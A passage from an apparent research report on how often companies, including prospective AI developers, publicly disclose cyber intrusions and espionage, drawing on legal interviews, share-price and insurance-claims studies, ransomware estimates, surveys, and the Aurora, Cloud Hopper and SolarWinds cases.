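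Many lawyers lost confidence in these protections after a 2020 ruling in a case about a breach at the bank Capital One, so they avoided having a report at all. One lawyer explained that if the other side in a lawsuit demands the report, "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases.

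Government agencies get little in writing either. One law firm never gave regulators documents and offered to answer their questions orally instead. Most of the lawyers were willing to brief law enforcement, and several said the FBI was comfortable with spoken updates. But one lawyer noted that the Federal Trade Commission often asks for anything a company has shared with another agency, which gives companies a reason to share less with any agency.

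Legal privilege protects communications, not the facts of an intrusion, so it does not excuse a company from a duty to disclose. But it can make the company's decision harder to review later. If executives decide that a theft was immaterial after hearing only oral briefings, a regulator who questions the decision two years later will have few records to check it against, and some of the people who gave the briefings may have left.

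Espionage might be an exception. One lawyer ordered a full forensic report only when the intruder had taken no personal information, reasoning that nobody outside the company would see the report. If other lawyers do the same, companies may have quite thorough private records of research theft.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common these practices are. They did not interview companies' own general counsels, who are probably closer to the disclosure decision than outside lawyers. The lawyers most opposed to written reports tended to work for firms that handle large numbers of small incidents for insurers. A leading AI company would more likely hire a large, expensive firm, and lawyers at such firms were more willing to decide case by case.

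The researchers think lawyers exaggerate the risk of lawsuits, since most cyber incidents never lead to one. They propose that the law stop plaintiffs from using a company's response to an intrusion against it, and in exchange require the company to publish specified evidence about what happened. For espionage, the value of this exchange would depend on whether the duty to publish covered thefts of research.

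### The costs of disclosure and of silence

A company that discloses an intrusion may face lawsuits, lose customers' trust and alert the intruder. The risk of alerting the intruder mostly disappears once the company has removed them, so it is a reason to delay disclosure more than to stay silent permanently.

Companies that don't disclose an attack usually say it was immaterial, but their real reason is probably fear of lawsuits, according to *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which three accounting researchers summarize their own study. They write that lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. This seems to contradict Schwarcz and colleagues, but the accounting researchers studied public companies, whose breaches mostly exposed confidential data, while the lawyers' caseload includes many small incidents. A theft of research gives customers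 little to sue over, although shareholders might sue if the share price fell. Fear of lawsuits therefore probably explains silence about stolen customer data better than silence about espionage.

For espionage, the low chance of exposure may matter more. Let C be the cost of disclosing an intrusion, F the extra cost if outsiders discover that the company hid it (such as fines and lost trust), and q the chance that they discover it. Silence is cheaper when

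q × (C + F) < C, or equivalently q < C / (C + F)

Suppose that disclosing an intrusion would cost a company $50 million and that getting caught hiding it would cost $150 million. Silence then has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. If executives estimate that chance at 5%, the expected cost of silence is $7.5 million. At that estimate, getting caught would have to cost more than $1 billion before disclosure became the cheaper choice.

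Many ordinary breaches become public whatever the company does. Customers and card companies revealed the theft of payment-card data from Target, a US retailer. Hackers who stole 6.5 million encrypted passwords from LinkedIn published them to get help cracking them. A ransomware gang may announce an attack to pressure the victim.

A spy who copies research files leaves no ransom note and has no reason to offer the files for sale, and no customer notices a strange charge on a card. The intrusion could still become known through a government investigation, an employee who tells others, or a security company that finds the same intruder elsewhere, but executives may reasonably think each of these unlikely. They may still disclose for reasons the formula leaves out, such as a sense of duty to other companies the spy is targeting.

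### Share prices after disclosed and withheld attacks

Researchers can test some of this reasoning with attacks that companies kept quiet about until somebody else revealed them. In the full study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, examined 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies from 2010 to 2015. They took them from a commercial database and from the VERIS Community Database, and sorted them into three groups:

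- "Disclosing" attacks, which the company revealed before an outsider discovered them, or at the same time.
- "Withholding" attacks, which the company had known about for at least two days without disclosing them when an outsider found out.
- "Immaterial" attacks, which an outsider discovered and the company then described as immaterial. The researchers included 30 cases in which the company simply ignored the reports.

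They then measured how each company's shares performed relative to the whole market, starting the day before investors learned of the attack.

| Group | Attacks | Change to 3 trading days after | Change to 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing | 143 | −0.33% (not significant) | −0.72% (not significant) |
| Withholding | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Immaterial | 86 | +0.27% (not significant) | +0.95% (not significant) |

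Over the longer period, which the researchers call a month, shares of companies that had withheld an attack fell about five times as much as shares of companies that had disclosed one. Amir and colleagues conclude that managers tend to disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones. Two other measures support this conclusion, though less strongly. Withheld attacks scored 4.9 on a ten-point severity index, compared with 4.3 for disclosed ones. The damage averaged 1.8% of a company's market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but companies later put a figure on it for only 32 attacks across the two groups.

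Companies that withheld attacks had fewer stock analysts following them and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls than companies that disclosed them. High-tech companies made up 22% of the disclosing group and 9% of the withholding group. The researchers point out that high-tech companies may just be better at finding attacks quickly, so the difference may not mean that AI companies would be relatively open.

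#### How the researchers arrive at 40%

Amir and colleagues also estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack, using a 1985 model by the accounting theorist Ronald Dye. In the model, investors who hear nothing know that a company might be hiding an attack, so they value its shares slightly lower. The reduction equals the chance of a hidden attack multiplied by the average loss from one.

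A manager who knows the real loss compares it with this reduction. If the real loss is smaller, disclosure helps the share price, because the news is better than investors feared. If it is larger, silence is better for the price. At the point where the manager has no preference, the two are equal, so:

chance of a hidden attack = largest loss that managers disclose / average loss from a hidden attack

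The researchers use the 3.56% fall in the withholding group as the average hidden loss. They cannot observe the largest loss that managers would disclose, so they assume that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that maximum. This makes the maximum twice the average disclosed loss of 0.72%. The chance is then 2 × 0.72 / 3.56, or about 40%.

In this model, managers disclose once investors put the chance of a hidden attack at about 40%. That figure is a threshold for investors' suspicion, not the share of attacks that companies hide. Investors seldom have reason to suspect a particular company that strongly, so most managers who knew of a severe attack would stay silent.

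#### How far to trust the estimate

The 40% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the assumption about the spread of losses, the researchers can say only that the chance is at least 20%. When they use the companies' own damage figures instead of share prices, the chance rises to 69%. The 0.72% fall is also too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. If disclosed attacks had no effect on share prices, the formula would give a chance of zero.

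Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack. In the 38 cases with damage figures, shares of companies that had withheld an attack fell about 2.3 percentage points more over the short period than would be expected from the damage alone, although that estimate is also uncertain. If part of the 3.56% is a penalty for concealment, the loss from the hidden attacks themselves is smaller, and the true threshold is higher than 40%.

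The most serious weakness is that the withholding group contains only attacks that somebody discovered. The researchers correct for this statistically, using anonymous incident records, but nobody can observe how investors would have reacted to an attack they never heard of. Espionage is probably among the missing cases. About three-quarters of the 276 attacks exposed confidential data such as card numbers, medical records or passwords. Thefts of intellectual property share a category of only 58 cases with attacks that can disable a company's systems.

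The study also predates the SEC's 2023 rule, which requires companies to disclose the attacks that matter most to investors. But its comparison between mild and severe attacks, which is more convincing than the 40% figure, suggests that managers had the most reason to hide those attacks, and that motive probably still exists.

### Evidence from executives' share sales

Some of the companies in the withholding group may have been investigating the attack in good faith when an outsider revealed it. The same three researchers looked for signs of deliberate silence in a later study of 192 attacks, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Disclosure*. At companies that withheld attacks, top officers sold unusual amounts of stock after the attack and before investors learned of it. These officers were likely to know about the attack and to influence the decision on disclosure. The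 researchers found no significant insider trading before attacks that companies disclosed themselves. Only 33 of the 192 attacks were withheld, but the pattern is hard to explain if the officers expected to disclose soon, since disclosure would have exposed their sales.

The officers were less likely to sell shares if their company was incorporated in a state that requires companies to report breaches to the attorney general. The researchers think a clear duty to report discourages both silence and trading. But a company's duties under breach laws depend mainly on where the affected people live, so its state of incorporation is a poor guide to which laws applied.

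Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, used insider share sales to check companies' reported discovery dates for 250 incidents disclosed between 2010 and 2021. Insider sales rose sharply in the ten days before the reported date and then returned to normal. About 24% of the incidents had extra sales before that date. Lin and She infer that some companies knew earlier than they admitted. The pattern was more common after severe incidents and where the company faced a disclosure deadline, and less common where it had strong internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits.

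Share sales are indirect evidence, and this study covers only incidents that companies eventually disclosed. Still, it suggests that companies could evade any deadline that starts at discovery by misstating the discovery date. The 2018 study relied partly on companies' own statements about when they learned of an attack. If some of those dates were false, its disclosing group may include attacks that companies had withheld.

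*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, is an early test of the SEC rule. It finds that companies have been more likely to report breaches on Form 8-K since the rule took effect, so investors learn of them much sooner after discovery. The first filings are shorter and less specific than other breach disclosures. The results cover only breaches that became public, so they show that disclosure has become faster but not that it has become more common.

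### Penalties, audits and the incentive to look

A government could try to make silence more expensive by fining companies that fail to report. Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, use a mathematical model to ask when this works. The 2015 workshop version of their paper sets out the steps:

1. Two identical companies each decide how much to spend on preventing breaches. A breach at one can spread to the other.
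2. A breached company detects the breach 80% of the time in the main examples.
3. If it detects the breach, it decides whether to report it to an authority. Reporting costs the company money and publicity. The authority uses the report to help the other company protect itself, so the company that reports gets none of the benefit.
4. The authority audits some of the companies that reported nothing. If it finds a breach, the company pays a fine as well as the costs it would have paid for reporting.

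In this model, a company reports only if the chance of an audit is at least C / (C + F), where C is the cost of reporting and F is the fine. The earlier calculation gave the same threshold for the chance of accidental exposure. Without audits, companies won't report however large the fine is, because they never have to pay it.

The audits could be very expensive. If the fine equals the cost of reporting, the authority has to audit half of all companies. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme calculate that it would need more than 40,000 audits. A fine nine times the cost of reporting would cut the required rate to 10%. Keeping reports confidential would also help, since a company that expects no publicity has less to lose by reporting.

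But larger fines also hurt honest companies. An auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it, so both kinds of company pay. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult to set fines so that the law does more good than harm. Their model also assumes that auditors find every breach, whereas in a real espionage case, an auditor might arrive after the spy had left and the company had deleted its logs.

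Penalties can make companies search more or less hard for intrusions, depending on whom the law punishes. In the model, a company can be fined even for a breach it missed, so it has a reason to look for breaches and report them to avoid the fine. The model holds the detection rate fixed, so it does not calculate this effect. In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme let companies choose between spending on detection and spending on prevention. In that paper's model, companies subject to reporting rules spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, but some ways of enforcing the rules can shift money back to prevention.

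A law weakens companies' incentive to search for intrusions if it punishes only those that knew about one. Most of the duties described so far start when a company discovers an incident, becomes aware of it or has reason to believe it happened. Once the company in the invented case finds the spy, it must consider whether it has to disclose the theft and what might happen if it doesn't. It would have faced neither problem if it had never found the spy, so a heavier penalty for concealment weakens the incentive to search even further.

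Such a penalty could raise the disclosure rate (s) and lower the detection rate (d). In the earlier example, victims detected 20 of 50 intrusions (40%), and two of those 20 (10%) became public. If a new penalty doubled the disclosure rate to 20% but halved the detection rate to 20%, the public would still hear of two intrusions, but victims would know of only ten.

There is little evidence that fear of litigation makes companies search less for intrusions. Some lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed worried that clients would avoid thorough security assessments because the results could be used against them in court. Most interviewees considered this risk more theoretical than real, because preventing an intrusion is worth far more than avoiding an awkward document. They were discussing assessments made before a breach, but the same argument applies to searching for a spy, who can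 keep copying research until someone finds the intrusion. There is clearer evidence that fear of litigation affects what companies write down. For example, one lawyer who received a damning assessment of a client's security told the assessors to leave it in draft.

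## Measurements of the gap across all cyber incidents

To count undisclosed incidents, researchers need a source besides public records that records incidents whether or not they become public, such as an insurer's claims files or a criminal gang's own list of victims. They can then estimate what share of those incidents reached the public record. That share would be the disclosure rate (s) if the second source held every detected incident of a given kind, but every source misses some incidents, and the result depends on which ones.

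Researchers use "under-reporting" both for failing to tell the police and for failing to tell the public. The best evidence on public disclosure comes from insurance claims, while most ransomware studies and business surveys measure reports to the police or other authorities.

### Insurance claims compared with public incidents

A company with cyber insurance has a financial reason to tell its insurer about an attack, even if it tells nobody else. Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022), in *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*, therefore treated insurance claims as a complete record. Their claims data covered more than 30,000 US policies from several insurers. For the public record, they used data from Advisen, as Romanosky had. It included more than 100,000 US incidents gathered over several decades.

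They did not look up each claim in the public data. Instead, they compared how often incidents occurred in the two sources among companies with similar revenue:

correction factor = claims per insured company per year / public incidents per company

A factor of 10 means that insurers see ten incidents for every one that the public can find, a disclosure rate of 10%. The factor exceeds 100 for the companies with the lowest revenue and approaches 1 for those with the highest. An attack on a well-known company is more likely to make the news and to affect enough people for a state to publish a notice.

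The estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents appear in public databases comes from the study itself. Sangari and colleagues scaled up the number of public incidents at each level of revenue, summed these to estimate the true total, and compared that total with the number of public incidents. (They write that they scaled by the reciprocal of the factor, but under their own definition that would shrink the count, so this is probably a wording error.) The result mostly describes very small companies, because the vast majority of US companies have revenue below $1 million, so it offers little evidence about a large AI developer.

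#### A worked example

The correction also depends on the type of incident. Sangari and colleagues estimated a factor for each of three types, which a user multiplies by the factor for the company's revenue. Suppose a public database lists four ransomware attacks on companies whose revenue factor is 10. The factor for ransomware is 5.29, so the full correction is 10 × 5.29 = 52.9. The estimated total is then about 212 attacks, of which about 2% are public.

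The table repeats the calculation for the other types, and for large companies with a revenue factor of one.

| Type of incident | Type factor | Share public if revenue factor is 10 | Share public if revenue factor is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking that compromises data | 0.76 | 13% | 131% |
| Social engineering (tricking employees) that compromises data | 1.59 | 6% | 63% |
| Ransomware | 5.29 | 2% | 19% |

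The under-reporting factor for ransomware is about seven times that for hacking. Sangari and colleagues think this is because the law required companies to disclose compromised data but not ransomware. Their estimate for ransomware is uncertain, though, with a range of 1.1 to 5.5 in their validation tests.

#### Errors in both directions

The share of incidents that are public cannot exceed 100%, so the 131% in the table means that the two sources do not cover quite the same incidents. Retail is a more extreme case. Its industry factor of 0.09 implies that, for a company with a revenue factor of one, the public record holds about 11 times as many incidents as the claims data. The industry factor is 1.20 for professional, scientific and technical services and 4.20 for wholesale trade. Sangari and colleagues suggest that their method of multiplying separate factors may not work for retail.

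Some features of the data probably make the gap look too small. Companies may not claim for losses below their policy's deductible, so even the insurers' record is incomplete. The formula for public incidents also doesn't divide by the number of years, although those incidents span decades and the claims rate is annual. If the researchers used the formula as written, they overstated the frequency of public incidents, which might explain some of the factors below one.

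Other features have the opposite effect. The researchers' company database lists far more businesses with fewer than 15 employees than the US census does, which makes public incidents look rarer among small companies and raises the factor for those companies. This affects the 3% estimate most because small companies dominate it. Companies that buy insurance may also differ from those that don't, for example because they expect more attacks.

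The finding that small companies' incidents are much less likely to become public probably holds despite these problems, because the difference is so large. The exact factors are much less reliable.

### How much a single public list misses

An incident missing from one public database may still be public elsewhere. *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting*, a 2023 University of Tulsa study by Hajizada and Moore, measured this by comparing companies' annual reports to the SEC with Hackmageddon, a volunteer-run list of attacks in the news. The study covers 2017 to 2022, before the SEC's current rule took effect.

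In that period, 7,809 companies used the word "cyber" in at least one annual report, usually to describe a general risk. Hajizada and Moore checked a random sample of 1,300 of them and found that they had disclosed 20 actual attacks, only five of which were on Hackmageddon. If the sample is representative, the 7,809 companies disclosed about 120 attacks in their annual reports, and about 90 of those were not on Hackmageddon.

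The gap in the other direction was also large. Hackmageddon listed 110 attacks on companies with publicly traded shares, and the companies mentioned only 46 of them in their annual reports. (The figures do not quite fit together, because 46 shared attacks and 90 missed ones would make 136 rather than 120. A sample containing only 20 attacks cannot give precise totals.)

Hajizada and Moore describe the 64 attacks missing from annual reports as substantial under-reporting to the SEC. That may be too strong, because the SEC's guidance at the time concerned significant incidents and companies decided which ones qualified. Every attack in the comparison was already public in at least one place, so neither gap measures secrecy. But anyone who relies on a single list will mistake some poorly publicized incidents for undisclosed ones. Advisen should miss fewer incidents than Hackmageddon because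 it draws on both news reports and SEC filings. Even so, the share of incidents that are public somewhere is probably higher than the 3% estimate.

Ransomware was the easiest type to find, with 59% of cases appearing in both sources. Of the 13 intrusions that were neither ransomware nor data breaches, 11 appeared in only one source. Theft of research would probably belong in this group. The numbers are small, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the types of attack the two sources cover.

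### How many ransomware victims tell the police

Ransomware is easier to measure than most attacks because several outside groups learn about it. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) combined three lists of attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022: one from the police, one from a company that helps victims recover, and one from leak sites, where gangs publish the names or data of victims who refuse to pay.

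The overlap between lists gives an estimate of how many attacks are on none of them. Among companies with more than 250 employees, 19 victims appeared on leak sites, and 10 of them had reported to the police. If leak-site victims were typical, about 53% of all victims would have reported. The police had 48 reports from these companies, so the total would be about 91 attacks.

This simple estimate is too low if the lists tend to include the same victims. Meurs and colleagues partly corrected for this by using the third list and each company's size, and estimated 138 attacks on large companies.

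| | More than 250 employees | 51 to 250 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated attacks | 138 | 219 |
| Reported to the police | 48 (35%) | 75 (34%) |
| Named on a leak site | 19 (14%) | 21 (10%) |
| On at least one of the three lists | 57 (41%) | 88 (40%) |

Companies reported about 35% and 34% of attacks to the police. Meurs and colleagues give these shares as 41% and 40% in their summary, but their figures include attacks known only from the recovery company or a leak site.

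Even these rates depend on the choice of statistical model. Another model that fitted the data about equally well roughly doubled the estimated number of unseen attacks, which would lower both police rates to about 21%. The researchers had some reason to prefer their own model, because they got almost the same totals when they left out small companies, whose data were unstable. They considered their estimate for small companies unreliable.

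A government survey of Dutch businesses in 2021 and 2022 found higher rates, with 48% of large victims and 43% of medium-sized ones saying they had told the police. The true reporting rate for companies of this size may therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

The study does not show how many victims told the public. The leak-site figures come closest, but they count attacks that criminals, rather than victims, made public. The criminals do not name every victim and may leave out companies that pay.

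#### The view from inside the Hive gang

In July 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the control panel of Hive, a ransomware gang that attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, according to the Justice Department (2023). Agents could see whom the gang was attacking even if the victims did not report it. They offered more than 1,300 victims the keys to unlock their files.

Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement during the seven months the FBI had access to the group's network (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023; Axios, *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks*, 2023).

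Wray's figure comes from a criminal gang's own records, which are about the best source a researcher could have, but it is a round number given at a press conference, and he did not break it down by country or victim size. He was also urging companies to call the FBI, so a low figure suited his message. Some victims may not have reported because the FBI had already contacted them, in a few cases before the gang had locked any files. Others may have told their local police without the FBI knowing. The share willing to report may therefore have been higher than 20%.

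Wray's figure is lower than the main Dutch estimates, but not lower than the alternative model's estimate. The difference may be partly due to the type of victim. Meurs and colleagues cite earlier research on Deadbolt, ransomware that mainly hit individuals and small businesses, which found that only 2.8% to 5.1% of victims told the police.

### What UK businesses tell outsiders

Surveys can include victims that no insurer or police force knows about. The latest, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Of these, 40% had told someone outside the business about the most disruptive one.

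Businesses that told an outsider often told a computer-security contractor. Only 204 businesses had told anyone other than a contractor of this kind or a parent company. Of those, 26% told a bank or card company, 9% told Action Fraud, the national reporting center for fraud and cybercrime, and 6% told the police. Because these 204 make up no more than 40% of the affected businesses, at most 2.4% of all affected businesses told the police directly.

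This rate is far below the ransomware figures, mainly because the survey covers much milder events. Phishing was the most disruptive problem for 69% of the affected organizations, and the median cost to businesses was zero. Many of these attacks probably failed and so were not intrusions. Of the businesses that told nobody outside the company, 72% said the incident was not significant enough to report.

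In *When do businesses report cybercrime?*, Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2021) studied 1,965 affected businesses from the 2018, 2019 and 2020 rounds of the same survey. Again, about 40% had told someone outside the business, but only 8% had told a public authority such as the police, a regulator or the tax office. The odds of telling an authority were 2.8 times as high when the attack had caused some harm.

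The survey also recorded cases where the incident "was publicly declared". These made up 0.07% of the answers, apparently from businesses that had told an outsider, which is less than one business after the researchers weighted the answers to represent all UK businesses. The figure suggests that companies very rarely announce ordinary attacks, but it is too small to use as a disclosure rate. It also comes from asking businesses whom they had told, which is a poor way to find out whether the public knew.

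Survey respondents can only report attacks they noticed, and they may not admit to all of those, even in confidence. An executive who has kept a theft of research secret from investors has little reason to mention it to an interviewer.

### Why these rates transfer poorly to espionage

These studies are a poor basis for estimating how often AI companies disclose espionage. One study's 3% estimate implies that about 33 incidents occur for every public one, while the same study's factors for hacking at a large company imply that the public hears about every incident. Neither figure describes the theft of research by a spy.

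The factor for hacking is particularly misleading because it is low partly due to the breach laws, which seldom apply to stolen research. Theft of research is more like ransomware in this respect, since ransomware had no similar disclosure requirement in the period studied. But ransomware causes disruption that is hard to hide, so at a company of a given size, espionage is probably disclosed less often than ransomware. This is an inference from companies' duties and incentives, since none of these studies measured espionage separately.

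The sources that make the gap measurable also tend to miss espionage:

- **Insurance claims.** A spy who copies files may leave the victim with no immediate loss to claim for. The company might claim the cost of an investigation, but if it did not, the theft would be missing from the supposedly complete record.
- **Overlapping lists.** The Dutch method can estimate unseen attacks only if they had some chance of appearing on the lists. A spy has no reason to name a victim on a leak site, and a company that recovers from ransomware has no locked files to restore after espionage.
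- **Surveys.** The UK survey asks about the most disruptive attack of the year. A company that had suffered both a long theft of research and a brief website outage might describe the outage.

These sources also provide very little information about the detection rate (d), because victims knew about nearly all the incidents in them. Multiplying the number of known espionage cases by a correction factor from insurance claims would at best add back the intrusions that victims detected but did not disclose.

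Rates of reporting to the police may not apply to espionage against AI companies either, but it is unclear whether they would be too high or too low. A ransomware victim can pay the gang and avoid the police, whereas a company that suspects a foreign intelligence agency may need the government's help to identify the intruder. An AI company with government contracts might also be unusually willing to call the FBI. Such a company could report intrusions to the authorities often and still disclose almost nothing to the public.

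Severity complicates any adjustment. The UK results suggest that businesses are more likely to tell authorities about harmful attacks, while Amir and colleagues found signs that managers hide the most severe attacks from investors. Both could be true, since a severely attacked company has more reason to seek help and more to lose from publicity. A company might therefore be more likely to report a theft of valuable research to the FBI than a minor theft, but less likely to disclose it publicly.

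A better measurement would need something like the Hive operation, in which investigators obtained the attackers' own list of victims. For espionage, someone would need access to a spying group's servers or files, and would then have to check which of its victims had ever disclosed an intrusion.

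## Espionage cases in which silent victims were later identified

Spying groups' lists of victims seldom become public, but in a few espionage campaigns a government, a security team or a group of journalists has counted the victims. Dividing the number of victims that spoke publicly by the number counted gives a rough disclosure rate for espionage.

The estimates below depend on what counts as public disclosure. Some companies announced an intrusion, some confirmed it after the press named them, and some put a vague sentence in an annual filing. Each estimate therefore has a low figure, which counts only clear statements, and a high figure, which also counts doubtful ones.

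### Aurora: one victim speaks for many

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an intrusion from China in which the attackers stole intellectual property. Google disclosed it on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China*, a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. He wrote that the attackers had similarly targeted at least 20 other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals, and that Google was notifying them.

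Drummond called the announcement an "unusual step" and said Google took it partly because the attackers were interested in the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. In the same post, he said Google would stop censoring its search results in China. Most espionage victims have no similar political point to make.

The campaign became known as Operation Aurora. Adobe also acknowledged an attack. Intel told investors, in a list of business risks, that a "recent and sophisticated incident" had occurred around the same time as Google's, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Intel targeted by January cyberattack*. In the quoted passage, Intel did not say whether the same attackers were responsible.

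Some of the other names came out by accident. In 2011, the activist group Anonymous stole emails from HBGary, a security company. eWeek's *HBGary E-mail Says DuPont Hit by China's Operation Aurora Attack* reports that the emails identified DuPont and Morgan Stanley as victims.

CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, an entry in a software foundation's catalog of attacks, puts the number of victims at more than 34 organizations. If only Google and Adobe count as having disclosed an attack, the disclosure rate is 2 in 34, or 6%. Adding Intel and using Google's own minimum of 21 victims, including itself, gives 3 in 21, or 14%. Other victims may have made statements that these sources do not mention, which would raise both figures. eWeek reports about 200 victims and attributes that figure to Google, but Google's announcement said only "at least twenty" others.

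### The companies named in the 2014 indictment

In May 2014, US prosecutors accused five Chinese military officers of hacking, or trying to hack, six organizations between 2006 and 2014. The Justice Department named all six: Alcoa, Allegheny Technologies, U.S. Steel, Westinghouse, the US subsidiaries of the solar-panel maker SolarWorld, and the steelworkers' union.

The first three were public companies, and none had reported the thefts to investors, according to Claims Journal (2014). Prosecutors said the hackers had taken:

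- at least 2,907 emails and about 863 attachments from Alcoa, including senior managers' messages about an acquisition it was planning with a Chinese state-owned company
- the usernames and passwords of at least 7,000 employees at Allegheny, a day after a board meeting of its joint venture with another Chinese state-owned company
- the names and descriptions of more than 1,700 computers at U.S. Steel, which was fighting a trade dispute with Chinese companies

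Alcoa and Allegheny said the thefts were not material. The US attorney general, Eric Holder, called the range of stolen secrets "significant". Both assessments could be right, since Holder was concerned with American competitiveness and the companies with their own shareholders.

Alcoa also pointed out that its annual filing for 2013 had mentioned past breaches "in which information was taken". The theft of the emails had begun in 2008, and the filing did not mention Chinese hackers, so a reader could not have identified the intrusion from that sentence. The disclosure rate for the three public companies is therefore zero, or one in three if Alcoa's sentence counts.

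The companies may not have known about all of this at the time. Hillary Sale, a law professor, told Claims Journal that outsiders did not yet know what the companies had known or when they had learned it.

### Cloud Hopper: suppliers that did not tell their customers

From at least 2014, a Chinese group called APT10 broke into companies that manage computer systems for other businesses, then used that access to reach those companies' clients. US prosecutors charged two alleged members in December 2018. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* lists at least 14 victim companies by industry, such as "a mining company", but names none of them. It also describes an older campaign by the group against more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. The only victims it names from that campaign are government bodies,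 including two NASA centers.

Journalists identified many of the victims instead. *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019) drew on 30 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents, and named eight service providers, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM and Fujitsu. According to Carrier Management (2019), it also identified more than a dozen clients, among them the telecom equipment maker Ericsson and Huntington Ingalls, which builds nuclear submarines for the US Navy. Six months later, *Ghosts in the Clouds* (Barry and Volz, 2019) raised the number of providers to at least a dozen and reported that the hackers had stolen records from "scores of companies".

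Stubbs and colleagues mention only one victim that had disclosed an incident. Sabre, which runs travel reservation systems, did so in 2015 without naming the company that managed the affected servers. One company out of at least 21 is a disclosure rate of about 5%, or 2% if "scores" means around 50 companies.

Many of the clients could not have disclosed the intrusions because their suppliers had not told them. Former HPE employees told the reporters that managers had cautioned them against telling Sabre everything. In 2016, HPE's lawyers ordered staff not to discuss an investigation called White Wolf with anyone outside it. Jeanette Manfra, a US cybersecurity official, said the government had asked service providers to notify their customers but could not "force their hand". HPE did tell some customers. American Airlines said HPE had notified it of an incident in 2015, and that it had found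 no evidence that its own systems were compromised.

A supplier that stays silent about an intrusion lowers its customers' detection rate (d) as well as its own disclosure rate (s). This matters to any company that keeps its secrets on another company's servers.

In January 2024, a month after the SEC's rule took effect, HPE did disclose an intrusion. It said in a filing that hackers had taken data from a small percentage of its mailboxes since May 2023, and that it suspected the Russian group Cozy Bear (Fortune (2024)). The rule may explain the change, but Microsoft had also just revealed an intrusion by the same group, which made disclosure less awkward.

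### SolarWinds: about 100 victims and hundreds of letters

In 2020, hackers whom US officials later linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 organizations downloaded it. The White House (2021) announced in February that the hackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and that investigators might find more.

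*Wide-ranging SolarWinds probe sparks fear in Corporate America* (Bing, Prentice and Menn, 2021) reports that by September 2021, only about two dozen companies had been publicly identified as affected. If all of them had identified themselves, the disclosure rate after nine months would be about 24%. But outsiders probably named some of them, since security researchers were publishing lists of likely targets. If half had identified themselves, which is a guess, the rate would be 12%.

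The hackers went further into only a small subset of the 18,000 networks that received the update, so 100 is the better denominator for espionage. Two dozen is about 24% of 100, compared with about 0.1% of 18,000.

Scores of companies referred to the hack in their SEC filings, but many mentioned it only as an example of something that might happen to them. Most of those that said they had installed the software added that they did not believe the hackers had taken their most sensitive data.

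#### What the SEC asked the victims

In June 2021, SEC staff wrote to companies that the SolarWinds intrusion might have affected. The staff offered not to recommend penalties for poor disclosure of the intrusion if a company answered voluntarily and first made any required disclosures it had missed.

The staff also asked about any other unauthorized access by outsiders that had lasted more than 24 hours, whether or not it was material, according to the SEC's guidance to recipients (SEC, 2021). The amnesty did not cover these incidents. Bing and colleagues report that the request covered incidents since October 2019 and that hundreds of companies received letters.

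Complete answers would measure the disclosure gap unusually well, because they would list detected intrusions whether or not they were material. But the investigation was confidential, and the only hint of the results came from an unnamed consultant who worked with dozens of the recipients. The consultant told the reporters that "most companies have had unreported breaches since then", but did not say how serious the breaches were or how many involved spies.

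In 2024, the SEC was still asking technology and telecom companies for internal messages about the hack, partly to learn what they had known but not disclosed, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Ramps Up Massive-Hack Probe With Focus on Tech, Telecom Companies* (2024). That October, it announced settlements with Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast. The largest penalties were $4 million for Unisys and $1 million for Avaya, according to *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, the SEC announcement reproduced by Dissent (2024).

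All four cases concerned what the companies had told investors, so they show poor disclosure more than total silence. Unisys described cyber risks as hypothetical in two annual reports although it knew of the compromise, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces Settlements with Four Issuers regarding Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2024). The SEC also found that Unisys lacked effective controls for reporting potentially material incidents to senior managers and the people who decided on disclosure, so some of its silence may have resulted from staff not telling executives about incidents.

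The two dissenting commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, thought the SEC was using hindsight to demand "immaterial information" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb, 2024). If they were right, the omissions did investors little harm. The omissions still seriously hindered anyone trying to count victims of espionage, because an intrusion described as a hypothetical risk looks the same as no intrusion.

### Salt Typhoon: confirmation after the press reports

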